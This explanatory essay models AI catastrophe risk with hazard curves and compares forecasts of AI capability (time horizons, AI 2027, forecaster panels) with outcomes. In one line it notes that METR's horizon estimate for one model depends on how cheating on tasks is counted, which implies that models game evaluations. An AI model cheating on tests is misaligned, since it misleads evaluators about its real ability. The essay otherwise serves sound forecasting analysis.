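The effect of task length also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A half-life measured on software tasks would therefore be a poor guide to the same agent's performance on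 long document-processing tasks.

Zhao suggests cutting each realistic task off at several points and running every version many times. If an agent's success on the first hour, first two hours and first four hours of the same project falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, the hazard falls during the task. METR's tasks each have only one length, so its data can't show whether this happens.

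Forecasters can measure agents' reliability on short tasks directly instead of calculating it from the 50% horizon. In the 10-hour example, the constant-hazard curve predicts one failure in about 145 six-minute tasks, and the Weibull curve predicts one in about 23. A few hundred varied tasks would be enough to distinguish between these two failure rates, whatever the cause of the failures.

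## Constant yearly risk in forecasts of AI catastrophe

When the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe changes from year to year, forecasters have to add it up over all the years. If the total is H, then

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H)

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) starts from a constant hazard, for which the cumulative hazard H is the yearly rate times the number of years. The table compares a constant hazard with two that change over time, all three starting at 2% a year.

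| Years ahead | Flat at 2% | Doubles every 5 years | Halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 10% |
| 25 | 39% | 99% | 13% |
| 100 | 86% | nearly 100% | 13% |

After 25 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.5 for the flat hazard, 4.5 for the rising one and 0.14 for the falling one. More than half of the rising hazard's total comes from the last five years. The falling hazard adds almost nothing after the first two decades, because its total can never exceed 0.144. Under the falling hazard, there is therefore an 87% chance that the catastrophe never happens.

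A constant hazard chosen to match the total risk over the 25 years still overstates the risk in the early years. The rising hazard averages 17.9% a year over the period, and a flat hazard of 17.9% also gives a 99% risk by year 25. But the flat hazard gives a 59% risk for the first five years, when the true figure is 13%.

Sandberg concludes that reducing ongoing risks early is important, and the formula shows why. Suppose a government can halve a constant 2% yearly hazard either now or in 25 years. Acting now lowers the cumulative hazard H by 0.25, which makes survival to any date after those 25 years 28% more likely.

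### What a record without disaster can show

AI research began in 1956, and there has been no AI catastrophe in the 70 years since. The chance of this is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over those years. If H were above 3, the chance would be below 5%, so the absence of a catastrophe is strong evidence against a constant hazard above 3/70, or about 4.3% a year.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far limits only the past hazard. If the hazard had been a flat 2% a year since 1956, the probability of no catastrophe by now would be 25%. If it had instead doubled every five years to reach 2% today, the probability would be 87%, because nearly all the earlier years would have been very safe. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore three and a half times as likely under the rising hazard as under the flat one. Yet the rising hazard, if it kept doubling, would make catastrophe almost certain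 within 25 years, while the flat one would not.

For most of those 70 years, AI was also too weak to cause a catastrophe. If only the last three years count, the same calculation can't rule out any yearly risk below about 100%.

A record without catastrophe is more useful for estimating natural dangers than the dangers of a new technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. The estimate draws on the long history of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. Asteroids and volcanoes are probably about as dangerous now as they were 100,000 years ago, so their past risk is a fair guide to their present risk, which nobody can assume about a new technology.

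### Uncertainty that looks like a falling hazard

Suppose the hazard really is constant, but a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4% a year. The average is 2.05%, which gives an 87% risk over a century. The correct figure is the average of the two risks, not the risk at the average rate:

1 − (e^(−0.1) + e^(−4))/2 = 54%

The gap arises because survival is evidence about the hazard rate. A world with a 4% yearly hazard will probably not last 50 years, so a forecaster who is still alive then should suspect that the hazard was low all along.

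| Years survived | Chance that the rate is 4% | Estimated hazard now | Cumulative risk, seen from the start | Risk at a flat 2.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.05% | none | none |
| 25 | 27% | 1.2% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 12% | 0.6% | 46% | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.2% | 54% | 87% |

The statistician Frank Proschan proved in 1963 that a mixture of constant hazards always behaves like a falling one. He was trying to explain why the pooled failure rate of air-conditioning units on a fleet of Boeing 720s fell over time even though each aircraft's rate looked constant. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman made a parallel argument about discounting. If the right discount rate is constant but unknown, the far future should be discounted at close to the lowest possible rate, because the scenarios with high rates soon count for almost nothing.

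The gamma-Poisson estimate for event counts does the same with a range of possible rates. With starting values equivalent to a guess of 2% a year (one event in 50 years), the risk over t years is t/(50 + t). This gives 33% over 25 years and 67% over a century, compared with 39% and 86% if the hazard is known to be 2%.

A forecaster who puts a best-guess yearly rate into the constant-hazard formula will therefore overestimate long-run risk, even if the hazard never changes. Over a single year the error is negligible. The estimate falls because the forecaster's opinion changes, not because the world is getting safer. In the example, the true hazard is 4% or 0.1% throughout.

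### When advanced AI arrives

Many of the feared catastrophes need a more capable AI than exists today, so the hazard rises over time. If advanced AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, and the hazard is 2% a year once it arrives, the risk of catastrophe is 2% over the first five years, 26% over 25 years and 83% over a century. A constant hazard of 2% a year starting today would give 10%, 39% and 86%. The overall hazard rises in the first case because two events with constant hazards must happen in sequence, whereas uncertainty about the size of a single constant hazard makes the overall hazard fall over time.

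The arrival rate need not be constant either. Davidson's (2021) report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. It begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. If a trial is a calendar year, the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

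Davidson rejects this result, because Laplace's rule implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build, and chose an X between 100 and 1,000 for calendar years, with 300 as the central value. With X = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/379, or 4%.

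He then redefines a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report, describes the other two definitions, a 1% rise in total researcher-years and a 1% rise in the computing power used to develop AI. The chance per trial stays constant, but the chance per year now depends on how fast the field is growing.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
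|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The increase from 4% to 8% in the chance of AGI by 2036 is easy to reproduce. Davidson assumes that a typical research field adds about 4.3% a year to its total effort, so 300 typical years contain about 1,270 steps of 1%. If AI research has grown by 11% a year since 1956 and continues to, it made about 670 of these steps by 2020 and will make another 170 by 2036. This is about two and a half times as many steps per year as in a typical field, and with these numbers the formula gives a chance of 8%.

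The 15% figure for computing power is also partly due to giving half the weight to a late start date, when researchers could first afford as much computation as a human brain performs. With that start date, earlier failures are not counted. Using only the 1956 start date gives about 12%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson's defence is that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over the total input that AGI will need, and that the method can express a wide enough range of such distributions. This is mathematically sound, but it doesn't settle which input to use, and that choice changes the central estimate almost fourfold.

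The estimated chance of success per trial, which falls after every failure in Davidson's trials, could also rise. Davidson also considers the assumption that the required computing power is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 tenfold steps between 10²¹ operations, roughly two weeks of a human brain's activity, and 10⁴¹, an estimate for all of evolution. With 20% set aside for larger amounts, each step starts with a 4% chance. Once 15 steps have failed, the next has a 10% chance, because few possibilities remain. This version gives a 15% chance of success by 2036 if spending on computing power grows slowly, and 29% if it grows fast.

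Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It combines the trial definitions and leaves some probability that AGI is impossible. This implies a yearly chance of about 0.5% up to 2036 and 0.2% afterwards. The drop comes mostly from his assumption that research and spending on computing power will grow much more slowly after 2036. The pattern of a higher yearly chance followed by a lower one still holds, but the percentages are out of date because he deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and wrote when GPT-3 was the largest training run.

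### A peak in the yearly chance

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, makes a similar argument but puts the peak earlier. Computing power for AI is growing about threefold a year and the research workforce is also growing fast, but money, chip factories, electricity and talent will probably limit both from around 2028 to 2032. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls substantially.

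If each 1% of growth counts as one of Davidson's trials, tripling every year amounts to about 110 trials a year. 80,000 Hours thinks growth could slow to about 50% a year if chip production becomes the bottleneck, which amounts to 41 trials. As a rough estimate, with a constant chance per trial, the yearly chance would drop by almost two thirds.

The article's own scenarios imply a gentler drop in the yearly hazard. The article gives about a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years and a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the hazard is about 16% a year until then and 12% a year from 2030 to 2035. According to the article, these probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. AI could prevent the drop by earning enough to pay for more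 chips or by taking over from human researchers.

A flat yearly chance would be too low before the peak and too high after it. If the main danger comes when advanced AI arrives, the hazard of catastrophe peaks in the same years. If the danger comes from living alongside advanced AI, the hazard stays high after the peak.

### Constant risk over many centuries

Philosophers who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, have asked what a constant hazard implies for the very long run. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

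V = v·(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% a century.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)·r, without affecting later centuries, the gain is f·v, whatever the value of r. Surviving this century is worth v plus a future of value V, which adds up to v/r. The cut makes survival more likely by f·r, and f·r times v/r is f·v. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, and each is worth half a century of human life. When the constant risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less because later centuries are also riskier, and the two effects cancel exactly.

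Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises the value of cutting risk far less if the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, the value of a century grows with the square of time. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. If every century is instead worth the same, even a 10% cut in every future century's risk is worth only five ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

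Thorstad argues that the best escape is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because technology has outrun humanity's ability to handle it, and it will drop to a low level if humanity gets through. With a risk of r for N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe

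V_safe is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first term is always less than v, so any very large total has to come from the second. The table gives the total for r = 20% and f = 10%, in multiples of v. Without a safer future, every cell would be 0.1.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% a century | 0.01% a century | 0.0001% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 | 16,000 |
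| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3.0 | 290 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

So the perilous period must be short and the later risk extremely low. Thorstad thinks this combination is probably false. Quantities rarely start at a moderate level, rise sharply, and then fall permanently to almost nothing, and a claim that risk will do so needs a specific explanation.

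One defence of assuming a constant risk is that the alternatives are odd too. Humans have survived about 3,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible at a 20% risk per century, so anyone who puts today's risk at 20% already believes that it has risen enormously. It could now stay high or fall again, and neither assumption is the natural default. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century would leave only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving another ten million years.

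These replies weaken the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is wildly improbable, but they don't show that it is true. Risk could also rise and fall repeatedly. *How bad would human extinction be?* proposes a "Great Filters" hypothesis, in which humanity passes through several periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the case with only one such period. A forecaster who assumed constant risk during a quiet stretch between two filters would badly underestimate the risk from the next one. The disagreement is about what drives the hazard.

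### A hazard that depends on technology

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard is a function δ(A) of the technology level A, and A rises without limit. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite.

Even if the hazard falls over time, the chance of surviving forever can still be zero. If the hazard starts at 2% a year and falls as 1/(50 + t), the probability of surviving to year t is 50/(50 + t), which approaches zero as t grows. If the hazard instead halves every 50 years, the cumulative hazard H never exceeds 1.44, and the chance of surviving forever is 24%.

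The model also separates the hazard per year from the hazard per stage of technology. Suppose humanity must cross a dangerous stretch of technology with a hazard of 1% a year. Crossing it in 100 years carries a 63% risk, compared with 39% for 50 years and 86% for 200 years. Faster progress brings the dangerous years forward, which raises the near-term hazard but lowers the total. Someone who looked only at the yearly rate could wrongly conclude that faster progress is more dangerous overall. Stopping partway is the worst option, because the hazard then stays at 1% a year forever.

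The argument assumes that later technology is safer, and it doesn't give a reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up consumption for safety:

consumption = A·x

hazard = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here x is the fraction of the technology's potential that society uses, δ̄ is a constant, and β is larger than both α and 1. If α = 1, β = 2 and technology improves fourfold, society can halve x, which doubles consumption and leaves the hazard unchanged. Or it can cut x to a quarter, which leaves consumption unchanged and cuts the hazard to a quarter. Richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the best policy is to choose more safety as they grow richer. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, even though better technology by itself always raises it, and this gives an economic mechanism for the time of perils.

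The model's support for the hypothesis depends on whether real governments behave like its planner, which is doubtful for AI. Competing companies and countries each gain from moving fast but share the danger with everyone else. The basic result also requires all technologies to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology turns a finite total hazard into an infinite one. Faster AI progress without equally fast progress in AI safety looks more like this example than like all technologies speeding up together.

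Some of the danger may come from each new technology rather than from time spent at a given level of technology. If each new technology carries its own one-off chance of disaster, developing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. The yearly hazard is then proportional to the pace of progress. If AI development has doubled its pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, a yearly risk that was right for 2024 would now be half the true figure.

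### The curve matters more than the data

In 2026 Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three hazard models for estimating the probability that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. The models were a time of perils, a chain of stages with competing risks at each, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop. The median estimate ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49. These medians are equivalent to constant hazards of about 0.001% and 0.07% a year.

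Of the model's inputs, only the natural background rate had a firm empirical basis. For the rest, Sepulveda-Jimenez used forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in predicting world events) tried to persuade each other. Because the model estimated the risk of collapse rather than extinction, it needed a parameter to link the two, and the data put almost no constraint on that parameter's value. Results differed more between hazard shapes than the uncertainty within any one shape. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's choice of structure.

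The range probably overstates the effect of shape alone. The 0.01 is labelled "post-alignment", which suggests a future in which people have already worked out how to make AI safe. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference between two situations, and a forecaster could narrow it by learning which one applies.

### Where would a yearly rate come from?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimating the probability of human extinction through AI at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no such reference class. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroid strikes are the exception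 among extinction risks, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones.

Even with data on small events, extrapolating to extinction can be unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extended the trend in deaths from terrorist attacks to the whole of humanity and got a rough estimate of a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. A very slight bend in the fitted line would change that estimate about a thousandfold.

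Past civilisations look like a more promising reference class, but none of them had advanced AI, so even a well-measured rate of collapse would not carry over. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that they ended at a roughly constant hazard, meaning an old civilisation was about as likely to collapse in a given year as a young one. By Proschan's result, a mixture of sturdy and fragile civilisations, each with a constant hazard, would show a falling hazard overall. The constant overall hazard therefore suggests either that all the civilisations were about equally fragile or that each became more fragile with age.

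Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability is only a guess without a reference class or a tested theory. The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 had a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even after months of discussion, the upper quartile of the experts and the lower quartile of the superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. A good track record can't settle who is right. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. With the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly.

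The objection is strongest for the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe once it exists. It is weaker for the arrival of advanced AI, where researchers can at least measure computing power and the length of tasks that AI completes. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the objection to public policy, and do not object to forecasts that companies or academics make for their own use. A government that declines to name a probability must still decide how much to spend on AI safety, and that decision implies some view of the risk. But the government can avoid giving a falsely precise yearly rate, which the forecasts support even less than they support a total probability.

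If the experts' 3% risk by 2100 is spread evenly over 78 years, the hazard is 0.04% a year, about a fiftieth of the 2% in the examples above, and the risk by the end of 2030 is 0.3%. With the same 3% total, the risk by the end of 2030 is 1.3% if the hazard halves every ten years and 0.01% if it doubles every ten years. The same forecast for 2100 is therefore compatible with near-term risks that differ by more than a factor of 100.

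Forecasts for three dates are enough to show whether forecasters expect the yearly risk to rise or fall, though not whether they are right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates a yearly rate for the time of perils from the tournament's forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

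## Forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but several forecasts of AI capability in 2025 and 2026 can already be compared with results. Forecasts for 2026 that relied on the long-run growth rate were mostly too low. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed a rising rate, was too high for 2025. Many of the errors also came from a wrong starting level or from a measure that didn't match what people wanted to know.

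### A long-run rate carried into 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains her reasoning. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the figure to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

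Starting from five hours, her range implies 1.6 to 3 doublings in a year, with a median of 2.3. On the tasks METR used at the time, the horizon had doubled every 109 days among models released since 2024. At that rate, it would double 3.3 times in a year and reach about 50 hours, so the recent trend was already above her 80th percentile.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the estimate literally. She was more impressed that the model had some success on 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that AI agents had written a C compiler and other large programs that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, about two doublings above her old median.

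Most of that revision is to the growth rate. METR later put GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 6.6 hours, so Cotra's starting level was about 0.4 doublings too low. If 100 hours is right, the other 1.7 doublings come from faster growth than she assumed.

Cotra's January forecast and her revised one may both be wrong. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the longest measured horizon was about 16 hours by May, already past the 20th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. After that, METR's tasks were too easy to give a reliable figure. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol falls below Cotra's original range or far above it, depending on how METR counts cheating. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, the January forecast was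 about half a doubling too low, and the revised one was more than a doubling too high.

Horizons this long may also stop being a good measure of ability. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can usefully split a month-long project but not a one-hour debugging job. If most long projects are made up of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size. Its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

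### Misses in both directions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had expected somewhat more progress on software tasks in 2025 than he had seen by GPT-5's release. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but he thought the faster pace might be a one-time bump from o3. He then expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months for the next year or two, though he considered a somewhat shorter one quite likely.

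By the spring of 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months. A doubling time of 3.5 months rather than 5.5 gives 1.25 more doublings a year, which makes the horizon 2.4 times longer at the end of the year. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning and from higher spending per task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why he came to expect faster progress in 2026 instead.

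He said a key place where he had been wrong was the length of horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, an error separate from the growth rate. He had expected these horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the result. The gap between 4 and 20 is 2.3 doublings, nearly twice the error that a year of using the wrong doubling time would produce.

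According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had fitted a rate of 13.6 points a year to its earlier models. A speed-up of 1.3 would raise that to 17.7 points a year, and a speed-up of 1.9 would raise it to 25.8.

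The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt, because METR's ratio includes causes other than AI. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, which would leave a speed-up of about 1.7, still well above his range. For all developers together, however, METR's ratio was 1.4, barely above his range.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 as a detailed story rather than a median forecast. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so it's reasonable to grade it as a rough forecast.

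In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own AI 2027 scenario. For each prediction, it compared the actual pace of events with the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that events moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall.

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
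- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- **Time horizon at 80% success.** Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

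The team got 65% by averaging by category. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

The grade for how much AI speeds up software research was low partly because the starting estimate was too high. The team wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) explained that the team had since lowered its estimate for early 2025, and that its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

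An error in the starting level distorts this kind of grade most in the forecast's first years. Suppose the forecast rate is exactly right, but progress started one year behind the forecast. The grade would be 0% after one year, 50% after two and 67% after three, even though the pace never changes.

By mid-2026 the overall grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It rose partly because progress sped up and partly because the team dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team's largest miss by then was public interest in AI, which a survey showed had not risen.

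After METR's report on Anthropic, the same team concluded that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance, thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. On time horizons, though, the scenario is probably still ahead of reality. A central trajectory at the scenario's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam estimates about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Even at METR's fastest published rate of one doubling every 89 days, the remaining 4.9 doublings would take 14 months.

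The AI Futures Project revised its own forecasts in both directions as evidence came in. Its timelines lengthened during 2025. In early 2026 it cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), and Lifland moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland also set his own at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In mid-2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November, his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. If the 2027 date is right, his adjustment made his coder forecast worse.

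### Benchmark tasks and real work

In November 2026 Naam compared benchmark trends with how AI performed on the work that staff at AI companies give it. In that work, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and the horizons in the original *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

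If the gap between benchmark results and real work stayed constant at 33 times, or about five doublings, benchmark-based forecasts of real work would be 1.8 years too early at METR's pace since 2023. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a bigger problem for these forecasts.

The speed of growth depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks unaided. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table is based on METR's curve, fitted to these four figures with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

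| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon on real work at OpenAI doubled 2.4 times a year, a little below METR's rate of 2.8 since 2023 and well below its 4.1 since 2024. At 80% success, the horizon barely grew, which supports Naam. The 80% result is weaker evidence because it extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more down to 15 minutes.

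A high success threshold can also hide progress when some tasks are impossible as given. If 15% of requests are too vague to complete, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and finds that the main conclusions hold, but how much to adjust is a guess.

A further problem is that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, a caution from OpenAI reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for serving models. Moving a tenth of all assignments from monitoring to serving code would therefore cut the average success rate by more than five points, even if the AI stayed the same. OpenAI's September report, *Research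 acceleration* (2026), found that staff were delegating longer and higher-level work, which lowers the average, but also more monitoring and technical help, which raises it.

The best reply to Naam is that a gap between clean benchmark tasks and messy real work doesn't refute the benchmark trend, because they are different kinds of work. METR says that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR also bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Such experts do much of the work inside an AI company.

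Greenblatt disputed the widening in the spring, before these data came out. He thought horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing quickly. His estimate of the gap now looks too small, since in the fit above OpenAI's 50% horizon in March is about an eighth of GPT-5.2's on METR's tasks. His view that the gap was not growing quickly holds up better, at least at 50% success.

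iXBT also reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 for Epoch AI's since late 2024, so OpenAI's models did not slow down on benchmarks. Naam's critique is therefore strongest against anyone who uses a benchmark doubling time to forecast when AI will reliably do real work. It says much less about whether the benchmark trend itself will continue.

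### Panels of forecasters

Individual forecasts attract attention partly because they turned out strikingly right or wrong. Asking a panel fixed questions in advance avoids this selection effect. For 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The starting scores include o3's results, which were announced as the survey was opening.

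| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high ones, so they misjudged what companies would publish rather than how fast AI would progress. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

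The largest miss was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.93 doublings. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on August 2024 data for OpenAI, but revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The outdated figure accounts for 0.45 doublings of the error. The other 0.48 came from underestimating growth, since the forecast implied a 3.4-fold increase and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

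The panel also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The panel's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three related questions are too few to judge the panel by. Its forecast was too high on another question: it expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

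In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe over much longer periods. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
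| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Neither group assumed a constant hazard. At a constant hazard, the experts' 12% would imply a 1.3% risk by the end of 2030, nearly four times what they forecast for that date. The superforecasters' 2.13% would imply 0.2%, more than 20 times their forecast. In both groups, the implied yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050.

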